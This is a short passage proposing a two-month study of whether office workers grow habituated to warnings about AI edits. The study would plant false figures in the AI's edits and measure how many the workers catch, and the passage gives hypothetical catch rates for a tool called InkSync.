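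To measure habituation, researchers could give office workers one of these designs for two months, plant occasional false figures in the AI's edits, and correct any the workers missed before the document went out. If workers caught 44% of the false figures in the first week and 25% in the eighth, most of the benefit that InkSync's warnings showed in five minutes would have disappeared.
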